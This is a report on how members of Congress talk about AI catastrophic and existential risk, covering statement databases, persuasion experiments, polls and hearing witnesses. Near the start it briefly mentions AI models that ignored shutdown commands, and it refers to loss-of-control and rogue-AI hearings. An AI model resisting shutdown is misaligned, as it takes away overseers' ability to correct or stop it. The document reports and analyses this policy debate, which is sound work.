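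Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and Roe left them off the graphs. Some may have said nothing about AI, and the web search may have missed statements by others. Roe checked every quotation printed in the post and some of the scores, and knew of at least one minor mistake in the wider collection. These checks catch invented quotations but not missing ones. Roe's list of members who take AGI seriously does not include Scott Perry, who pressed a witness in June 2025 about AI models that ignored shutdown commands, or Neal Dunn, who asked Jack Clark that month whether he should be worried. They may have scored too low for the list, or Claude may not have found the transcripts.

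Amram's online database, the AI Risk Record, gives members letter grades. An A or a B means a member has made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, gets what Amram calls a strong A. He has posted on X that the most advanced AI models "pose risks for all of humanity today". Chuck Schumer, whom Van Hollen is challenging for Senate majority leader, gets a B. As of November 19, 42 senators and 120 House members in the Congress that meets in January 2027 had an A or a B. Amram also records members' positions on four safety topics and plans to update the site every week.

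Claude produced the first version of these grades too. Amram then checked the grades of nearly every senator and changed a few, but checked those of House members less thoroughly. House members make up about three quarters of the 162, so most of the total depends on grades that no person has reviewed closely.

Amram also uses two terms interchangeably, describing the 42 senators first as taking "catastrophic risk" seriously and later as taking "the existential stakes" seriously. A catastrophic risk need not be existential, so some of the 42 may never have mentioned extinction.

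### Why 162 is not eight times 20

Roe's figure is 20, but the post names 21 people who take AGI seriously. Roe thought a third of them were mainly or only worried about losing a race with China, so the figure is not a count of members worried about existential risk.

| Roe's description | Democrats and Sanders | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about safety | Blumenthal, Foster, Krishnamoorthi, Lieu, Sanders, Sherman, Wasserman Schultz | Hawley |
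| Worried about safety, with a qualification | Beyer, Murphy, Tokuda | Crenshaw, Nathaniel Moran, Rounds |
| Worried mainly or only about losing the race | Slotkin | Burlison, Crawford, Guthrie, Mace, Ricketts, Westerman |

Removing the third group leaves 14 members, and dividing 162 by 14 would raise the growth from eightfold to nearly twelvefold. The higher figure would be no better, because a member can also worry about catastrophe without expecting AGI. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote a framework in which four senators, including Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent, warned that advanced AI could help people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Reed and King took a catastrophic risk seriously two years before Roe's survey, yet neither is on Roe's list.

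Roe relied on Claude's web searches, while Amram also collects members' posts from X. A member who posted a warning on X in 2025 could therefore be missing from the first database and appear in the second without having changed position. The membership also differed, because Roe rated the Congress sitting in January 2026 and Amram rated the one elected in November.

Roe also counts old statements. For Brad Sherman, Roe cites his comparison of humanity's future to the fate of the Neanderthals, which Sherman was already making in 2008. For Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, Roe cites a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for predicting that AI will kill everyone. If old statements are never removed, the total can keep rising while members lose interest, and a decline like the one between the Senate hearings of 2023 and May 2025 would be hard to detect.

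A like-for-like comparison would begin with members who serve in both Congresses. Raters would grade each member twice under one rubric, first on statements made by January 2026 and then on those made by November. Both sets of statements would have to come from the same sources. Raters should not see the dates, because knowing that a statement followed the September warnings may lead them to read alarm into it. They would grade AGI, catastrophic risk and existential risk separately. A second person should also grade a sample, as in a transcript count.

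New members need their own count. If a worried candidate replaces an unworried incumbent, Congress has changed but nobody has changed their mind.

Anyone could easily start by grading Roe's published quotations with Amram's rubric. But this would not recover the statements Claude missed, so a researcher would also have to repeat the search with a cutoff date.

### Party

Roe found no obvious party split in how seriously members took AGI. The 21 names are ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent. The scores for existential risk looked mostly like noise, but most of the members with the highest scores were Democrats.

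Roe's instructions to GPT-4o may have affected that result. Roe told it that the most worried members were those who saw AI as a risk to humanity, "not just the US". In Sen. Bernie Sanders's announcement of the bill to ban superintelligence, for example, Sanders speaks of "the future of humanity", while his co-sponsor, Greg Casar, says that superintelligence could threaten "the security, freedom, and lives of Americans". A model following Roe's instructions literally would probably score Sanders higher, although both men want to outlaw the same technology.

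Roe also thought that members at the two ideological extremes might be more worried than moderates. A reader pointed out that Congress has few moderates, so a graph would show more worried members at the extremes even if ideology made no difference, and Roe agreed that this was possible. Comparing the share of worried members in each ideological group would be a better test than looking at where the points fall on the graph.

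The parties differ more clearly in their attitudes to AI in general. In June 2026, NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* described a third database, which the journalist Anusha Mathur compiled from statements and bills. She classified 256 members as "critical", "positive" or "mixed". Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% in each party took the opposite view.

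Mathur's categories combine objections about privacy, jobs, data centers and many other subjects, so a critical member may have no opinion on extinction. Party may affect what members want the government to do more than whether they think AGI is coming, which would explain the difference from Roe's result. A member can expect AGI within a few years and still want little government involvement. Republicans told Mathur they wanted a light touch, and Representative Tom McClintock of California wrote, "The less government is involved in this, the better."

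Membership in a new House group also leans Democratic. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, started on November 19, 2026, is an informal group of members who want to work on the subject across committees. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that seven of its 26 founders are Republicans and calls that number notable because the White House opposes regulating AI. The announcement names "loss of control over advanced systems" as a danger, alongside catastrophic misuse and threats to national security.

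Joining the caucus takes more commitment than posting a warning, especially for a Republican. Even if all 26 founders have an A or a B from Amram, they make up only about a fifth of the 120 House members with those grades. But a new group's first membership list is a poor measure of how many members care, since others may join later or prefer to work through their committees.

### Training and committee seats

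Roe noticed that three of the members most concerned about safety have some technical background. Bill Foster is a physicist who programmed neural networks, the kind of software behind modern AI, at a national laboratory in the 1990s. Ted Lieu has a computer science degree from Stanford. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, was studying for a master's degree in machine learning at age 75.

Roe put these facts under the heading "Those who know the technology fear it", but three people are too few to support that claim. It would also require a comparison with technically trained members who are not worried, which Roe did not make. Beyer was already a member of Congress when he enrolled, so an interest in AI may have led him to the training, rather than the other way around.

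Foster's explanation does draw on science. He said he had become much more worried over five years because of an analogy between AI systems and living organisms, whose evolved strategies are often deceptive. Beyer's argument needs no technical knowledge. He said that even if the chance of human extinction is one in a thousand, "one in a 1000 happens", and he compared it to hurricanes and storms. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, mainly defers to experts. She said "We might want to listen" after noting that people who helped create the technology call it an existential threat.

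A committee seat may matter as much as training, because it gives a member chances to speak about AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, Jill Tokuda and Nathaniel Moran are on Roe's list, and all three questioned witnesses at the China committee's hearing in June 2025. Roe admits that Tokuda's rating depends on very few statements, and the one in the post is her question at that hearing about losing control of AI. Without her committee seat, she might well have been one of the 151 members with no substantial quotations.

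Blumenthal and Hawley led the Judiciary hearings on AI, and Brett Guthrie chairs the House committee that oversees much of the industry. They might be on the list because they care about AI or because their positions require them to discuss it. A researcher could test these explanations by checking whether members who change committees start or stop talking about AI when they move.

### Members who expect AGI and fear losing the race

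A member can expect very powerful AI without fearing extinction. Nancy Mace has said that if America falls behind China in AI, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Guthrie compared winning the AI race to keeping the dollar as the world's reserve currency. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, suggested that AGI might be the race's finish line. All three accept that AI could transform the world, but the danger they describe in these statements is that someone else will own it.

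Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, has wondered whether people would have been better off if they had never discovered AI, but he thinks "the cat's out of the bag" and that what remains is a race. He is deeply uneasy about the technology but has no apparent wish to slow it down, so a database would score him much higher if it graded unease than if it graded support for safety rules.

Other members have fears that fit neither extinction nor the race. Hawley has said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". Transhumanism means using technology to take people beyond their biological limits. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, worries that AI's economic and "spiritual" effects could cause democracy to collapse. Mike Rounds talks about bad actors using AI to create pandemics. Roe counts all three as at least somewhat worried about safety, although only Rounds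 described a catastrophic risk in the sense used here.

Roe's scale for China has a similar problem, because it measures how much a member talks about China, not what the member wants to do about it. A member who never brings up China gets 0, one who cites it among other reasons for caring about AI gets 50, and one who treats it as the only reason gets 100. In September 2026, the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, published a letter from its AI working group to Donald Trump as he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The working group asked for closer cooperation between the two countries on AI safety, including testing and incident reporting. Its members could get the same 50 as someone who wants to beat China and also worries about jobs.

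Many members worry about both the dangers of AI and competition with China. Rep. Ted Lieu has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally". In July 2026 he told an interviewer that he was "still freaked out by AI", but also that Congress had to balance guardrails against innovation during the race with China, according to his *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026).

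Raters can disagree about the same member. Roe concluded that Ricketts was worried only about losing to China, while Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* called him an outspoken advocate of AI safety. One of the raters may have missed something, or they may have meant different things by safety.

### Public statements, private views and hearings

Roe and Amram rated what members say in public, which can differ from what they believe. The ranking member who anonymously told Andrew Solender that Jacob Coxon was wrong would not get a lower grade for it, because the remark can't be tied to a name. Members who doubt the risk have a reason to keep quiet when voters are worried, and worried Republicans have a reason to keep quiet when the president calls the danger a hoax. The databases could therefore overstate concern in one party and understate it in the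 other.

NOTUS found direct evidence that offices manage how their members appear. Mathur emailed every member to ask whether she had sorted them correctly, and anxious press staff soon wrote back. She moved about a dozen Democrats out of the "critical" group. One was Dave Min of California, who had warned at a roundtable that AI might lead to "a revolution on our hands". His office then sent a statement that praised "tremendous innovation" but also named risks, and she changed his label to "mixed". Min may have held both views all along, but his label depended on which statements Mathur had seen. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its boss was very positive about AI.

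Votes and bills are a partial check on statements. One reader of Roe's post, who had recently started working in policy, warned that a politician can express concern about a problem and still vote against every bill that addresses it, since a bill usually has some flaw to justify the vote. Beyer has gone beyond statements. He co-chairs the new caucus, and on the day it started he released an outline of AI safety legislation with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican (Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

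The databases are even weaker evidence of what happens in hearings. A member can post on X in a minute without a committee seat, whereas asking a witness about extinction uses up part of the member's five minutes and may bring an unwelcome reply. All 42 of Amram's senators could have earned their grades without asking a witness about loss of control. The grades would be more useful for studying hearings if each one showed where the member had spoken, so that researchers could count how many of the 162 had raised the danger in one.

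## Experiments and surveys: which framings move legislators and the public

Databases can record which members of Congress warn about AI, but not what persuaded them. Experiments provide better evidence of what persuades people because researchers randomly assign the messages. The results suggest that a story gets a legislator's attention about as well as expert information does, and that the public responds more strongly to threats to jobs and children than to extinction. None of the experiments below tested an extinction message on members of Congress, so applying the results to hearings takes some guesswork.

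### Emails to state legislators

In late 2021, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six messages. Some messages told a story, while others gave expert information with a fact sheet. A control group got only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The messages also differed in whether they stressed technological competition or ethical problems. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives two examples of the stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China and the other about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition software.

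In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) counted a legislator as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended a webinar that December. Compared with the control group, engagement was 28% higher for expert information and 34% higher for stories. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. Ethical messages did as well as economic ones, regardless of the legislator's party.

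These are relative increases, which can make a small change look large. If three in 100 control offices had responded, a 34% increase would bring that to about four. Clicking a link also takes much less commitment than holding a hearing, and a staff member may have clicked it.

Two other results have opposite implications for Congress. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more, and Congress has a large staff and long sessions. But legislators also responded more in states that had not yet passed laws on AI, and by 2026 Congress had been dealing with the subject for years.

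The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT's release, and its ethical story was about something that had already happened to a real person. It is therefore better evidence of how legislators respond to incidents than of how they respond to predictions. Its results are consistent with the response to the Hugging Face break-in, but they can't show whether legislators would have opened an email about human extinction.

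### Whether Congress follows the public

Daniel Schiff also examined whether members of Congress take up what the public is already discussing. His *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024) compared about 4.9 million public Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to identify three frames (innovation, ethics and international competition) and statistical models to see whether more attention from one group went along with more from another.

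Members of Congress together posted about AI roughly 6.7 times in an average week. When public posting rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, they posted roughly 1.5 more times, an increase of 22%. Congress's posting had a much smaller effect on the public's, about 2%.

| Frame | Rise in members' posts when public posts rise | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All posts about AI | 22% | Yes |
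| Innovation | 20% | Yes |
| Ethics | 13% | No |
| Competition | 4% | No |

Schiff concludes that Congress may listen to the public only when people discuss AI in general or its economic side. The ethics result only weakly supports this, because members posted about AI ethics only about twice a week, which would have made an effect hard to detect. Over the same three years, ethics grew from almost none of their AI posts to about half. Public posts on ethics grew much less, so something other than the public's posts was probably drawing members to the subject.

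People who use the hashtag #AI are also not typical of the public, and a news event could have prompted both them and Congress to post. Schiff warns against treating the relationship as proof of causation. He had no separate category for existential risk, and he notes that an "AI safety" frame became popular later. The study gives some reason to expect that members will talk more about AI when the public does, but no reason to expect that they will talk about extinction. Data from September 2026 would allow a better test, since many members were openly discussing extinction by then.

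### The distraction argument

Some critics believe talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of actual risks. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called the warnings a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI companies. David Thorstad argues that companies use such warnings to look responsible while avoiding pressure over misinformation, bias and other present problems.

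Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restate the argument in two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves;
- it lets companies steer public discussion toward the future;
- it leads politicians to write proposals about future AI.

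The second step is that anything with these effects distracts from the harm AI does today. So the argument is mostly about money and power, and much less about what ordinary readers worry about.

Swoboda and colleagues question the first step. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They add that extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. In response to the claim that executives dominate the debate, they point out that many academics and civil society figures also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

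The reply about signatures is the weaker one, since signing a statement is not the same as being invited to testify at a hearing. The May 2025 Senate hearing is better evidence against the claim about executives, because executives dominated it without help from talk of extinction.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the part of the argument that concerns the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 3,000 people split between the United States and Britain, and the third with 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines and their opening lines about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group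 read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

The participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group.

| What participants rated | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
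|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, uncertain |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, no clear effect |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no clear effect |

Only the −0.42 effect suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Reading about extinction made people somewhat more willing to believe in the risk, but did not consistently make them care less about bias or job losses.

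*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, overstated this result when it concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants answered after reading a few headlines, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. More importantly, a reader can worry about extinction and deepfakes at the same time, but a committee has a limited number of hearing days and a member has only five minutes for questions, so attention to one problem takes time from another.

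In the hearings compared earlier, existential risk lost attention to other subjects at least as often as it took attention from them. In June 2025, for example, Jill Tokuda's question about losing control of AI got no spoken answer. Fear of extinction might also lead a chair to schedule an AI hearing that would not otherwise happen, and members could then ask about elections or jobs, as they did in July 2023. A researcher could test the critics' claim in Congress by checking whether hearings on discrimination, fraud or privacy became rarer after a committee took up existential risk.

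The closest evidence about a government comes from Britain, where Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, found that the government changed its approach to governing AI in response to a sense of crisis and to talk of a threat to humanity. This suggests that the frame can redirect official attention, which experiments on readers can't show. The finding doesn't show that ministers neglected present harms. British ministers can change a government's priorities much more easily than any one person can change those of Congress, where dozens of committee chairs control their own schedules.

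### Extinction compared with jobs, children and weapons

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find out which messages might lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

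Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. The survey didn't test loss of control as a separate theme, so it can't show whether people would find it more compelling than extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk performed worst "across all demographics", but in their results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The method also measures only which messages people prefer, so someone who found all 18 persuasive would still have to pick a worst one. With three messages per theme, a single bad one can strongly affect the theme's result, which they say happened with mental health. All four authors work for organizations involved in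 advocacy or policy, though the result is unfavorable to campaigners who lead with extinction.

They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger outside their own experience. These explanations come from older psychological research, and the survey did not test them. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about their work but rarely connected it to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility, which complicates the case for talking about jobs.

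A British trial produced a similar result for extinction. In March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act after reading about various AI harms. Extinction motivated them least, scoring 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Both tests predate the Hugging Face break-in, which may have changed how people respond to such messages. The research company Engagious was running focus groups at the time. In its "dial tests", people turn a dial to show their reactions while they listen to a script. The script for the first round, on July 28 and 29, 2026, cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as reasons to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

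For the second round, in August, the company replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the break-in. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the change had a "sizable persuasive effect", and catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to the participants. But the company also added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropped an unpopular argument that AI makes people dumber. The summary doesn't give the number of participants or name a sponsor, so its findings are useful but only suggestive.

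Most of the August participants had not heard of the break-in before their session, although members of Congress had been proposing bills in response since July. If these groups were typical, most of the public learned of the break-in later than officials did, whereas Birkland's focusing events reach both at the same time. In that case, voters probably did not prompt the early response in Congress.

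The conservatives' reaction to the executives contrasts with the response to Jacob Coxon's warning in September. He may have been more believable than Musk or Altman because he had given up his shares, or his warning may have worked better because the break-in came first. The focus groups can't show which explanation is right, since none of the scripts featured an employee who had resigned.

The July participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which may be the most useful result for anyone drafting a bill. The full list in the August script included federal testing, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch". Conservatives were more receptive to particular measures like these than to "more regulation" in general. A member who wants such rules could therefore leave extinction out of the hearing and lose little public support.

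People who hear a longer argument may respond differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a discussion at Harvard of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterward, their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development was 70%. But people who attend such an event are not typical, and the survey had no comparison group. A hearing also gives witnesses time to develop an argument, but members often attend only for their own five minutes of questioning.

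### What voters believe and what they rank highly

Many voters say that AI may end humanity, but few rank AI among their top political issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026. In it, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, while only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled said extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

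The title is unfair to them, because a voter can care about AI and still put the cost of living and health care first. The figures also imply that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two, so most of the 6% who ranked AI that high must have had other reasons. If they write to their representative about AI, they will probably raise something other than extinction, such as jobs or a data center.

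The gap between belief and concern dates back to at least 2023. *Effective AI Outreach* quotes a survey from that year by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which 22% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, but an estimated 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life.

When asked about each risk separately, people can sound just as worried about losing control of AI as about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% were concerned about loss of control, and a June 2025 survey of five countries in which 57% were concerned about jobs. The difference appeared only when people had to choose between messages. Members of Congress make a similar choice when they decide how to use their time, so the rankings are probably a better guide to their incentives than the separate questions.

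Representative Bill Foster said that voters at home often named AI as their top concern, which seems to conflict with the 6% figure. Opinion may have shifted after the summer, or the voters who approach Foster may be unusually interested in AI. In a poll reported by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, more than two-thirds of voters agreed with the pause that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed. But agreeing with a proposal in a survey takes little effort and doesn't show how many people would base their vote on it.

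Who funds a poll also matters. The AI Policy Institute polled 3,969 likely voters in eight states in February 2026. In *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), the institute says it educates policymakers about the need for oversight to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence. Its sister organization employs Mark Beall, who testified on the subject in June 2025. The results may still be accurate, but these ties are a reason to check the wording of the questions before relying on them.

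### What officials and their staff say

The Schiffs followed their email experiment with a survey of state legislators, which they analyzed with the political scientist Robin Jacobson. Only 129 offices replied, about 2% of those invited, and people already interested in AI were probably more likely to respond. *How New Issues Become Polarized* reports that 73% of respondents considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, with little difference between the parties. Nearly two-thirds thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait.

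The parties differed more about how to regulate. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government rules, compared with 38% of Republicans. These percentages are rough because the sample included only about 43 Democrats, roughly a third of the total.

The researchers also followed real bills through state legislatures, showing how framing worked among politicians who had to vote. In 2019, Idaho considered a bill on software that assesses the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Supporters first warned that the software could be racially biased. Opponents disputed that there was a problem, so the bill's Republican sponsor began arguing instead that people had to be able to "see inside the black box". After he agreed to amend the bill, legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, then passed the bill unanimously.

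Jacobson and colleagues conclude that the parties cooperate more easily when AI seems to create a new problem than when it becomes part of an old dispute between them. For reaching the public, FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends concrete examples of harm to marginalized communities, to help people see AI as a matter of social justice, but in Congress those examples might draw AI into an old dispute and lose a bill Republican votes.

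The extinction framing has an advantage here because neither party has a long-standing position on it. That may be one reason the members Roe listed as taking AGI seriously came so evenly from both parties. The advantage is likely to shrink once members discuss remedies, because licensing and mandatory testing bring back the old argument about the size of government.

Surveys of people who work in Congress have asked more about legislation than about danger. In April 2026, 43% of respondents to a Capitol Hill survey expected Congress to pass protections for children online, but only 11% expected a federal AI framework to pass (Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026)). The gap is consistent with the appeal of child safety in the message tests, but it could also reflect the dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws. In another survey, 57% of congressional aides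 wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules (Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026)). Neither result measures how many aides fear extinction.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers, supported by the Future of Life Institute. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired senior officers, the sort of people committees invite to testify. Their answers suggest that a committee chair could find security witnesses willing to discuss loss of control, even for a hearing about competition with China.

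An experiment in an unnamed Southern state legislature is a possible model for testing these messages in Congress. The political scientist Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he had worked for a caucus there and briefed about 75 legislators in person. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and used random assignment to test whether the information changed legislators' positions. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus could run a similar experiment by briefing some House offices on loss of control and others on jobs, and comparing the questions their members ask at hearings. Members would talk to one another, which would blur the comparison, but their questions would be much better evidence than clicks on an email.

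## Witness lists, lobbying and funding: who brings the subject to Congress

Companies, donors and advocacy groups brief congressional offices, and some pay the salaries of people who work there. Because they choose which offices to approach, it is hard to tell whether they persuaded a member or found one who already agreed. The public record shows fairly well who had access to Congress and how much they spent, but it contains very little evidence that anyone's money put existential risk on a committee's agenda or kept it off.

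### Who testifies in Congress

Ban and colleagues sorted 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018 into 18 types by the organization each one represented. Federal officials made up a quarter of them, corporations about 9%, universities and think tanks 8%, and trade associations 6%. By the end of the period, the number of people testifying had fallen to about a fifth of its late-1970s peak, so each invitation probably matters more than it used to.

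They also measured how much analysis different witnesses offered. In transcripts of House hearings from 1997 to 2016, they counted words typical of analytical statements, as opposed to anecdotes and personal experience. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, private citizens and religious representatives the lowest. In a typical testimony of 1,923 words, officials used about 32 more of them than citizens did. The measure doesn't capture the quality of the analysis, so a confident forecast of extinction and a careful rebuttal might score the same.

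Corporations, researchers and officials all testify more often when a committee is not considering a specific bill. An exploratory hearing on AI is therefore likely to include both people who warn about the technology and companies that sell it.

Party control also affects who testifies. The share of witnesses from universities and think tanks, which averaged 9.3%, was about two percentage points higher when different parties held the House and the presidency. The share of federal officials was 2.6 points lower, mostly because of hearings on the president's own priorities. Democrats will control the House from January 2027 under a Republican president, so if this pattern holds, its AI hearings will have slightly more outside researchers, though the pattern doesn't show whether they will be researchers who fear extinction.

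Finding expert witnesses also takes staff time. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study new technologies, and its staff helped committees make sense of scientific research and weigh the claims of competing experts. A new Republican majority in the House ended the agency's funding in 1995.

Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied on the office most (Science, and Energy and Commerce) with the other committees. They estimate that the change reduced researchers' share of the witnesses at those two committees by at least 24%. The Republicans also cut committee staff that year, which may have added to the drop. Committees that lose their own experts have to depend more on whoever offers help. In *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban, Park and You argue that partisanship and close competition for power give party leaders and interest groups opportunities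 to control what legislators learn.

### Which witnesses raise the danger themselves

Eight of the hearings described earlier had 28 witness appearances in total. The eight are the four Senate Judiciary hearings of 2023 and 2024, three hearings held in 2025 (in May, on June 25 and in September), and the "Rogue AI" hearing of September 2026.

| Kind of witness | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
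|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Academics | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Former company insiders | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Think tanks and advocacy groups | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Groups that test AI models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Trade associations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Sam Altman and Brad Smith each count twice because they testified twice. Some people fit more than one row. Helen Toner, for example, worked at Georgetown University when she testified, but Leach also describes her as formerly in the industry, and she is counted here as an insider.

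Company representatives made up 39% of these appearances, compared with 9% across all the hearings that Ban and colleagues studied. No federal official testified at any of the eight hearings, although officials are normally the largest group of witnesses. The eight are not a random sample, and other committees have questioned officials about AI. But at these hearings, members who wanted a technical account of the danger had to get it from people outside the government, many of whom worked for companies with a financial interest in the answer.

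The next table covers six of the hearings and leaves out those of September 2023 and September 2024. "Raised it themselves" means that witnesses brought up existential risk or loss of control in an opening or written statement.

| Kind of witness | Raised it themselves | Raised it after a question | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Amodei, Clark | Altman (2023) | Altman (2025), Gaudette, Intrator, Montgomery, Smith, Su |
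| Academics | Bengio, Russell | | Marcus, Ohm |
| Former company insiders | Kokotajlo | | |
| Think tanks and advocacy groups | Beall | Hammond | Mahnken, Turner Lee |
| Groups that test AI models | Hobbhahn, Painter | | |
| Trade associations | | | Fabrizio |

Nicol Turner Lee mentioned existential threats only to say she was skeptical of them. The entries for 2026 come mostly from news reports, which may have missed a remark.

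The two company witnesses who raised the danger without being asked both worked for Anthropic. The two evaluators and the former insider all raised it too, but they were only three witnesses, and Josh Hawley had invited them to a hearing about rogue AI, which can prompt a witness as strongly as a question. Ted Cruz's all-company panel in May 2025 had nobody likely to bring up extinction.

A witness's field may matter more than their type of employer. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell study advanced AI, while Paul Ohm, a law professor, talked about who should pay for damage. So a chair could fill a panel with academics and still hear nothing about losing control of superintelligence.

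Senators' questions didn't always get witnesses to discuss the subject either. When John Kennedy posed a hypothetical in 2023, Altman discussed loss of control but Christina Montgomery of IBM did not. In 2025, Altman answered a question from John Fetterman without describing the danger.

### Fellows in congressional offices

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives heavily to work on catastrophic risks, supported 15 people in the first class of a technology policy fellowship. Its call for applicants, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, offered training, mentorship and help finding a host, with placements starting in 2022, before the Senate's first hearings on ChatGPT. Only some of the fellows worked in congressional offices, while others went to federal agencies and think tanks, and some specialized in biosecurity rather than AI.

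A separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, went on to run a similar program with Open Philanthropy as its first funder. Its fellows spend a year or two in Senate offices, committees, government departments or think tanks such as RAND and Brookings, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Most fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. The Horizon Fellowship took applications until August 30, 2026 for full-time jobs starting in 2027, when the new Congress will be hiring staff.

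In October 2023 Politico published an investigation of these fellows. According to Fortune (2023), many of Politico's sources called the arrangement a conflict of interest, but it is legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows on Capitol Hill and in federal agencies.

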